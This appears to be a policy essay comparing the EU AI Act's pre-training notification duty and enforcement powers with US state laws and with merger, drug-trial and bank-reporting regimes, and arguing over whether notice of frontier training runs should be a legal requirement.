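American officials knew about the launch of Fable because Anthropic had chosen to tell them. The European Union's AI Act instead requires a developer that plans to sell a frontier model in Europe to notify the European Commission, which interprets this as a duty to give notice before the main training run begins. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Three American states have also passed laws on frontier models, but none appears to require notice of a training run.

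### What a developer has to report

The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations presents a "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could seriously affect the EU market, public health, security or society. This threshold is a tenth of the usual American one. A cluster of the size in the 2024 BIS draft would pass it in about three days. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that the threshold is under review.

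*Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total computing before pretraining starts, because they allocate it in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify. A developer that reserves a cluster in March for a June run it expects to exceed the threshold should therefore notify in March. If its estimate is lower, it has to keep track of its computing and notify later if the run grows past the threshold.

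In the notification, the Commission asks only for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer calculated it. It doesn't ask for the start date, the location of the cluster or the expected capabilities, which Belfield thought a government would most want to know.

A developer that wants to argue that its model is an exception has to send more information. It should include actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises adding the architecture, the number of parameters and the training methods. The developer can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers a risky model risky even if it has good safeguards. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission may therefore learn more about models that their developers consider unremarkable than about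 models that everyone agrees are at the frontier, for which it may receive only two facts.

Developers send the notification to the AI Office through a secure platform, EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 sets no deadline for the AI Office to reply and no waiting period, so a developer can start training the day after notifying.

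Cloud companies have no duty to report their customers' runs. If a cloud company reported one anyway, the Commission could classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer for failing to notify. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* also describes a whistleblower tool that employees can use to report violations confidentially. Neither route is as reliable as a second set of compute figures would be.

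### Which powers apply during training

Once a model falls into the systemic-risk class, its developer must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission says these duties apply throughout the model's "lifecycle", which it considers to begin with the main pretraining run.

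Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties. Signatories send the AI Office their general safety framework and a report on each model. The report is the document most likely to describe dangerous capabilities, but it is generally due only when the model goes on the market.

If these documents aren't enough, the Commission can use a series of increasingly severe powers.

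| Power | During training | Once the model is on the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Yes |
| Test the model | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Yes |
| Demand measures to reduce a risk | Possibly, after a test has raised serious concern | Yes, after a test has raised serious concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Can probably block a future release | Yes |
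| Order the developer to stop training | No explicit power | No explicit power |
| Fine the developer | Yes, for instance for failing to notify | Yes |

Article 91 covers requests for information, which must state a purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model if that information is insufficient, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a test by issuing an alert.

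The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Access may include everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would show what the testers tried. A European tester could therefore insist on a version without safeguards and keep the test questions secret, both of which CAISI has to negotiate.

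*Article 93* allows the Commission to demand measures. Under *Article 101*, a developer that ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company that turns over 30 billion euros, the maximum would be 900 million, more than the computing bill for the 145-day run. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, so a fine would usually come long after the run was over.

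The regulation of July 2026 lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. Such an order would be the quickest European response to a frightening test result. The power may not survive a challenge in court, though. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions that let it write procedures for tests and fines, and neither mentions interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power.

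A more basic dispute affects everything in the middle column of the table. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that in the middle of a run it isn't yet a provider and has no general-purpose model, so the Commission can't question it or test the model.

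The Commission's answer is convincing on notification. Article 52 covers models that "will" meet the threshold, and according to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends (artificialintelligenceact.eu). That language would have little purpose if the duty began at release. The Commission's case for testing a partly trained checkpoint is weaker, because it relies mostly on the preamble's references to a model's entire lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A developer that wants to sell in Europe a few months later will probably cooperate anyway.

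The guidelines could also bring some models within the rules before their public release. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service it sells. If engineers used an unreleased model to run a commercial chatbot, for example, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market.

### How the Commission has used its powers

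The AI Office planned to change little in August. It had been holding informal technical talks with developers for a year, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes such talks as the first choice, with formal powers in reserve. OpenAI and Anthropic had also told the Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before making the incidents public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*, published on July 31.

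The Commission took formal action within four weeks. Borak (2026) reported on August 26, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29, which must be too late if Borak's report is right.

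Mondaq's account separates two sets of requests from the Commission that several news reports combined. One set went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. Combining the two makes it sound as if the Commission was investigating the security of 30 frontier developers, when the true number was probably much smaller.

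The Commission did not name the developers that received its security questions, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers had received no questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This gives companies a practical reason to take part in the informal talks.

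Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October 11 the Commission was reviewing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory test, a demand for measures or a fine since. Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and the requests at least show that it is willing to use them. But the requests responded to incidents that had already happened, and nothing public suggests that a notification of a planned run prompted any request.

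Outsiders know almost nothing about the notifications. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, with exceptions for trade secrets. No such list seems to be public, so nobody outside the Commission can check which developers notified before training and which did so later. The Commission could make this possible by publishing the names of released models with the date of each notification, which would reveal nothing about future runs.

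### Access to the strongest American models

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the Commission had no power to demand access to it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rules were inadequate for such models. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, replied by pointing to the powers that would start in August, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

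In July the Commission still relied on access that it had to negotiate with American companies, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). By mid-September it was building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. It would not say which versions of their models were involved, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). There is no public confirmation that the Commission itself has tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. It may have done so privately, but it has probably not done much independent testing of dangerous cyber capabilities, because it is still building its test environments.

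UK AISI tested Astra before release, even though it has no legal right to access any model. So far, experienced staff and good relations with developers seem to have mattered more than a legal power, though that power would become more important if a developer refused access.

The Commission's power to demand access might matter less if the US government objected. If an order like the one against Fable and Mythos 5 were in force when the Commission demanded access, the developer would risk criminal penalties at home for granting it and a fine in Europe for refusing. The developer would very likely obey the American order and withdraw the model from Europe.

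### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

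The Office of Emergency Services normally coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it can't demand a checkpoint or order a developer to do anything. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, which is what the cluster for the 145-day run costs every five hours.

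New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is somewhat stricter. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also register with the office, so it will know which companies to watch, but not what they are training. The office will assess developers and publish annual reports, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Financial supervisors are used to handling confidential company information, but the office will have to recruit people who understand frontier models.

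Illinois's SB 315 covers similar ground to the other two laws.

### One run under both systems

The two systems would treat the 145-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations differently. Suppose it starts on June 1, 2027, when all the laws in the table are in force. The developer is American, trains in Virginia, has signed the European code and plans to sell the model in Europe. It reserves the cluster on March 1.

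| Date | European Commission | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| About March 15 | Receives the compute estimate | Nothing about the run |
| June 1, training starts | Can request documents and access, on its own reading | Nothing about the run |
| June 3, the run passes 10^25 operations | The presumption of systemic risk applies | Nothing about the run |
| August 12, a checkpoint gives useful help with a pathogen | No automatic report | No automatic report |
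| November 1, staff start using the model | Can ask to test the finished model | California receives a summary of internal risks on the next scheduled date |
| December 15, release | Receives the model report and can restrict sales | The developer publishes a report on the model |

The Commission would have about eleven weeks before training started, in which it could ask for the missing dates and capability forecasts and reserve testers. It would learn about a run in Virginia well before any American agency had a right to be told. Its confidentiality rules would make it hard to share this information with the US government.

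Neither system guarantees that officials hear about the dangerous checkpoint in August. A bad test result doesn't count as a "serious incident" in Europe, where the term mostly covers actual harm and major security breaches, or as a "critical safety incident" in California. The Commission, unlike California, could have asked in June for the results of every checkpoint test, and the developer would have risked a fine for hiding one.

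If the Commission did learn of the result, it could consult the AI Board, test the checkpoint and demand measures to reduce the risk. It might argue that these measures include pausing the run. The developer would reply that the law names only sales as something the Commission can stop. The Commission would also struggle to enforce a pause in Virginia. It could more plausibly warn the developer that it would keep the model off the European market until the problem was fixed, which might be enough to sway a company that expects large European revenue. California's Attorney General could sue if the developer had promised in its published safety framework to pause at this point and then continued the run.

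The systems also differ if a thief copies the August checkpoint. In Europe, the developer would have to report the theft, because the Commission treats a serious breach involving a model's weights as a serious incident. In California, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the state would hear about it only after the harm had happened.

### Whether notice should be a legal duty

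A legal duty to give notice would most clearly help with a developer that would rather not talk, such as one in trouble with the administration or new to the field. It also treats competitors alike, so being open puts no company at a disadvantage.

A range of powers lets officials respond in proportion to what they know. In the Fable case, American officials had few options between a phone call and an export order, whereas the Commission could have demanded Amazon's evidence and Anthropic's response, tested the model itself and asked for a repair before restricting anything. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the whole system. It is also the easiest power to use, and companies are more likely to answer informal questions when they know formal ones can follow.

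Developers raise the serious objection that a legal duty may lag behind the technology. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, can adapt quickly while preventing a race to the bottom (Borak 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). The threshold of 10^25 operations supports their argument, since the 145-day run would use fifty times as much. If the Commission doesn't raise it, the AI Office will spend more and more time on models that are nowhere near the frontier. But their argument applies mainly to writing detailed safety measures into law. A duty to notify requires only a few facts about each run, and the Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation.

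A duty to give notice can also make developers less candid. Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is reasonable for a finished product, but a developer that expects officials to hold a frank forecast against it will write a vague one. Officials could reduce this problem by promising never to impose restrictions based on a forecast alone, and by fining companies that conceal results.

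Europe's hardest problem is that a developer can avoid the duty to notify by staying out of the European market. If it trains a model only for American customers, or uses it only for research, the Commission might never receive a notification. The United States could avoid much of this problem because the leading developers and many of their clusters are under its jurisdiction. Congress could require companies to give notice of any planned run above 10^26 operations on American soil, whatever the model's intended use, and require the cloud company to confirm the dates and the compute.

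## When a report leads to no action

The United States made AI developers report their training plans once, in 2024. Nobody outside the government seems to know whether officials did anything with the reports.

### The reports of 2024

BIS sent its survey to companies in January 2024 but did not publicly say which companies or how many. The survey covered the same subjects as the draft rule that followed, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). That rule would have required companies that had already given complete answers to report only changes, so at least some of the surveyed companies probably did answer in full.

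*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The survey was poorly suited to that purpose because companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for their tests, so officials could not easily compare different developers' results.

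BIS also had different decisions in mind, such as whether the government should "stimulate development" of certain models or invest in making them safer and harder to steal. An official who read a worrying answer could have recommended spending money but had no procedure for requesting a test or a pause.

The draft rule is the only visible result of the survey, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called a pilot when it announced the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order 360 days after the survey went out. During that time, no agency appears to have announced a test, security review or order based on the answers, or published an assessment based on them.

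Officials may still have used the answers. The answers are confidential, and the most likely uses, such as a call to a developer about weak security or a briefing for the White House, would leave no public trace. But an outsider can't tell whether officials read the answers carefully and found no reason to act, or never read them. The distinction matters because even in good reporting systems, most reports lead to no action.

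### Merger notices

Companies planning a large merger in the United States have to notify both the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and then wait. Until Congress passed this requirement in 1976, companies often completed a deal before the agencies could examine it. Courts were then reluctant to break up the merged company, even if the deal had been illegal.

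The waiting period is usually 30 days. If either of the two agencies wants to investigate, they agree which of them will do it. That agency can end the wait early, let it run out or issue a "second request" for more information. After a second request, the companies can't close the deal until they have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. They may then close if the agency still hasn't acted, and the agency can block the deal only by persuading a judge.

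Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The law allowed a second request in 1,944 of these. Of those 1,944, the agencies opened an initial investigation into about 9.7 percent, or nearly 190, and issued 41 second requests (2.1 percent). They took enforcement action against 18 deals, including two that companies had not been required to report. They sued over five and settled five, while the companies abandoned four and restructured four.

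More than 90 percent of merger notices led to nothing beyond a first reading. Officials still had to decide within 30 days whether each deal deserved more attention, and they publish how often one did, so the lack of further action isn't a failure.

In August 2025 the Commission challenged a $945 million takeover that would have combined the only two companies with ongoing clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. A federal court issued a preliminary injunction, and the companies dropped the deal. A merger notice gives the agency time to go to court before the companies merge, but the notice alone does not stop the deal.

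### Notices of new drug trials

A company or university that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application describing the trial. *The basics of preclinical drug development for neurodegenerative disease indications* lists the application's contents, including the trial protocol, manufacturing information, toxicology results and any previous experience with the drug in humans.

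An investigational new drug application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency puts the trial on hold, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). FindLaw's current copy has the same wording. The FDA can also let a trial start sooner. Unlike the antitrust agencies, it can impose a hold without going to court.

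When the FDA wrote the procedures for holds, one commenter argued that most holds should not take effect until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA replied in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its reviewers have little time to decide and the procedures have to fit that. A hold that took effect only after months of appeals would come too late to stop a trial that could begin on day 31.

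The FDA's main drug center received 1,960 investigational new drug applications in 2025, excluding a few categories, according to *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. Recent figures for the share it puts on hold are harder to find. In fiscal 2013 it put about 9 percent of first applications on hold, so the great majority of trials that year could go ahead after 30 days.

Some American officials now think this process is too slow. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reports that the FDA plans to try a faster procedure with outside reviewers and to take the first applications in 2027. China and Australia have found efficient ways to start early trials, and American officials worry about losing trials to them. A waiting period for AI training would draw the same complaint as soon as it began.

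### Suspicious-activity reports

Banks and other financial companies must tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when a customer's transactions look like money laundering or another crime. They filed 4.8 million of these suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which they must report even when nothing seems wrong.

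A filed report goes into a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. Users ran 63.9 million searches in 2025, including those by agencies that link the data to their own systems. Filing a report does not start a waiting period, and no official has to decide what to do about it.

The share of reports that anyone uses is hard to determine. FinCEN's best evidence comes from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In 2025, 11.7 percent of the cases they opened began with a bank filing, and 89.3 percent of those began with a suspicious-activity report. But 88.6 percent of all the cases they opened had at least one filing about the main suspect. Bank reports seem to help with existing cases much more often than they start new ones.

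These percentages describe investigations, so they don't show how many reports go unread. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, studied more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports from 2017 and found that only about 4 percent led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The figure is old and comes from a group representing banks, which dislike the cost of reporting. It may also miss cases in which an investigator read a report in the database without contacting the bank.

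The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has better data on the cash reports. Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement used FinCEN's own search portal to open about 5.4 percent of the reports filed, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

GAO has also criticised the evidence that the system works. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2 to 10 percent of users answered FinCEN's satisfaction surveys between 2018 and 2022, and that nobody could add up the results of investigations across the government because each agency kept its own records. The Justice Department started to fix this by expanding the database of a drug-crime task force, but closed the task force in 2025. FinCEN still reports that 91 percent of survey respondents find the data valuable, but cautions in a footnote that low response rates may make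 the results less useful.

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the whole system has failed. He estimates that 275 IRS investigations began with a bank report in 2025. He seems to have counted only those that began with a suspicious-activity report, since his method gives about 308 for all bank filings. The estimate also omits FBI investigations, because FinCEN doesn't publish how many start this way, but even so, few reports can have started a case.

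One small FinCEN program gets much better results. When criminals trick someone into sending money abroad, FinCEN can quickly alert its counterpart in the receiving country, which may be able to freeze the account. The program handled 392 referrals in 2025, involving $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze half of that money and returned $95.5 million to victims. FinCEN runs both systems, but in this one the staff know whom to call and what to ask for.

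### What turns a report into a decision

The table compares the three systems with the reporting rule that BIS drafted in 2024.

| | Merger notice | Drug-trial notice | Suspicious-activity report | BIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly number | 2,006 | 1,960 | 4.8 million | At most about 60 |
| Waiting period | Usually 30 days, longer after a second request | 30 days | None | None |
| Who decides | One of two antitrust agencies, then a judge if it sues | FDA | No particular official | Not specified |
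| Next step | Second request or lawsuit | Hold | Whatever an investigator chooses | More questions |
| If officials stay silent | The deal may close | The trial may begin | Nothing changes | Training continues |

The waiting period does the most to force a decision, because the company can't proceed until it ends and will press the agency for an answer. The BIS draft set deadlines only for the company, so if BIS had left a filing unread for three months, the company would have had no reason to complain.

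A waiting period is of little use unless someone has to decide what to do. The antitrust agencies have overlapping powers, but they agree early which one will handle a deal, so neither can assume the other is looking at it. No American agency has the job of deciding what to do about a training run.

When an agency does not respond to a report in time, the default rule determines who bears the consequences of the delay. Merger and drug law both let the company proceed, which protects it from an agency that is slow or short of staff. Under the opposite rule, any staffing problem that delayed the agency's review would also block the company. But letting the company proceed is safe only if the agency can usually finish a first review in time. It also helps if the agency can extend the deadline by requesting more information, as the antitrust agencies do with a second request.

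If the rules copied those for mergers, a developer that filed on April 15 for a run starting on June 1 could begin on schedule if it heard nothing by May 15. If the agency made a second request on May 10 and the company complied on May 31, the second waiting period would end on June 30, 29 days after the planned start. Leaving the cluster from the earlier examples idle for those 29 days would cost about $140 million. The developer could avoid this by filing in February, as long as it knew its plans by then.

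### Where the comparison fails

A wait before training suits a security review much better than a judgment about whether the model will be dangerous. A drug company sends the FDA results from tests on the drug itself, but a developer that files before training has no model to test, so officials would have only a forecast to study during a 30-day wait. They could still check who owns the developer, where its cluster is and how well it will protect the weights.

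The waiting period for mergers comes just before the step that is hard to undo. A developer can stop a training run and delete the checkpoints, but theft or publication of the weights is hard to undo. A government that mainly wanted to copy merger law's protection against irreversible harm would therefore put the wait before the model's first use or release, when there is also a model to test.

Antitrust officials must decide whether a deal may substantially lessen competition, and they have decades of court decisions to guide them. But AI testers have no agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous to train. If a law gave them 30 days to review a run but no standard, they might let every run through, or hold up whichever one worried them most at the time.

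An AI office would also find it harder to build up experience. The antitrust agencies make about 40 second requests a year. An AI office with 60 filings that asked for more information at the same rate would make one or two such requests, so its staff would get little practice, and outsiders would struggle to tell from its record whether it was too strict or too lenient.

A bank files a suspicious-activity report because something looks wrong, whereas a developer would report any training run above a certain size. Early notice is therefore closer to the reports banks file on large cash deposits, which investigators mostly don't open. But a busy branch may handle several such deposits a day, while only a handful of companies can afford a frontier training run, so each notice deserves far more attention than a cash report.

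### Whether reports are useful without action

Toner and Fist argue that the government should collect reports before it knows what it will do with them. They drew on workshops that two Washington research centers held in 2023, with technical advice from Microsoft and OpenAI staff. (Toner was also on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.) They concluded that agencies lacked the capacity for rules such as training licenses or compulsory tests, and that the field's practices were not mature enough to support them. They considered a register of frontier models feasible, and thought the office that ran it could be a "seed crystal" for greater expertise. US agencies have since tested models and restricted some of them, but they still have no register.

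Even if officials take no action when a report arrives, keeping it in a register would give them a baseline for judging later reports. If a developer forecast only a slight improvement in its next model's cyber skills, officials could check how its last three forecasts had turned out. A developer that usually underestimated its models would warrant an earlier test. Officials could also see when a company's new run was ten times larger than its previous one.

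Reports also give officials a contact at the company. This would matter most with a new developer or a cloud company that builds no models, because CAISI already knows the largest developers. But a contact isn't enough by itself. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks before releasing Fable and still got a 90-minute ultimatum.

Anthony argues that if bank reports mostly help after investigators already suspect someone, investigators could get a warrant and ask the bank then. Similarly, a government could wait until a model caused concern and then ask its developer about the training run. This is a good argument for leaving some details, such as the full architecture, out of the first report. It is a weaker argument for leaving out the start date and the cluster's location, because officials who learn these after the run can no longer help protect it. Anthony's privacy concern also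 applies more strongly to millions of bank customers than to fifteen technology companies.

#### Training compute as a warning sign

Most proposals for early notice use training compute to decide who has to report, but critics doubt that compute is a good sign of danger. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that it worked well while companies improved their models mainly by making pretraining larger, because regulators could track the chips and roughly predict the result. By early 2025, companies were getting large gains from "reasoning", which means letting a trained model work for longer on each question. A model from an ordinary training run might then become much more capable without crossing any compute threshold, and more companies might be able to build such a model.

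Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled. His broader point holds either way, because compute can't show what safeguards a model will have. For example, a report based on compute could not have distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which differed only in their safeguards.

A careful definition would solve part of the problem. Developers also use a lot of computing after pretraining to teach models to reason. The BIS draft counted reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as training, but it did not say clearly whether a company should add the stages together. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and the same again for reinforcement learning, the total would be above the threshold even though each stage was below it. The EU's AI Act avoids this ambiguity by counting cumulative compute. Neither the BIS draft nor the Act counts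 the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions.

Toner and Fist also think compute is an incomplete measure, and suggest combining it with test results, development costs or the number of users. Of these, only the cost is known before training starts. A rule could require notice of any run above 10^26 operations or a certain budget, which would catch some expensive projects that use computing in unusual ways. It would still miss a cheap but dangerous model, which officials would have to find by testing.

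The best defense of using training compute is that it helps officials decide whom to call, and it doesn't have to measure danger to do that. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training is a reasonable one to call. Compute is much harder to defend as grounds for stopping a run.

Companies might also try to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to bank customers who split a large cash transaction into several small ones. The Treasury responded in 1987 by making banks add up related transactions within a day, but banks told GAO that the rule is sometimes unclear. A rule that made developers count related training runs together would probably cause similar arguments, especially when a company reuses an old checkpoint in a new model.

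#### False alarms

Most reported runs will be harmless, and reviewing each one will take time from people who could have been testing a model. At the volumes BIS expected, this workload is tolerable. If each of 60 filings took two specialists two weeks, the year's work would need about five full-time staff. With 600 filings it would need 50, more than CAISI's present budget could pay for.

The number could grow that much if nobody raised the threshold. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. The computing used for training has grown much faster than prices, so a fixed threshold for AI would become outdated within a few years. BIS planned to update its threshold, but a law could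 go further and make the threshold expire unless officials renewed it.

Penalties can also produce too many reports. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in 2025 on companies that broke the bank-reporting laws. A bank that risks a fine for missing a suspicious customer, but loses little by filing a pointless report, will report when in doubt. A cloud company would do the same if it faced a large fine for missing a training run and had to guess what its customer was doing. It would be better to let the company report how much computing the customer had booked, which it knows, and let officials judge what the customer was doing.

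Feedback would also help. Banks told GAO that they wanted more information about current threats and advice on writing better reports. Law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track of which reports were useful, so FinCEN often can't tell the banks, according to MeriTalk's coverage of an earlier GAO study. An AI office that receives reports from 15 companies could call each one after it files.

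#### Mistaking receipt for oversight

A government that receives reports may come to believe that it is supervising the companies. Ministers can tell the public that every large training run is on file, and legislators may then see less need for tests or an emergency power. The 2024 survey carried this risk. The White House presented it as a way to know that models were safe, but BIS could not run the tests itself to check the companies' answers. FinCEN's figures show that this mistake can last, because an agency can count reports and searches for decades without finding out how many crimes they helped to solve.

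An AI office could prevent false comfort by publishing what happens to its reports every year, as the antitrust agencies do. This would be more useful than refusing to collect reports, which would also remove the false comfort but would leave officials knowing less. The office could state how many notices it received, how many it read before training began, how many led to questions, a test or a security visit, and how many it closed without action. It could do this without naming a company or revealing a future run. If the office had read only half of its notices in time, Congress would learn about it within a year.
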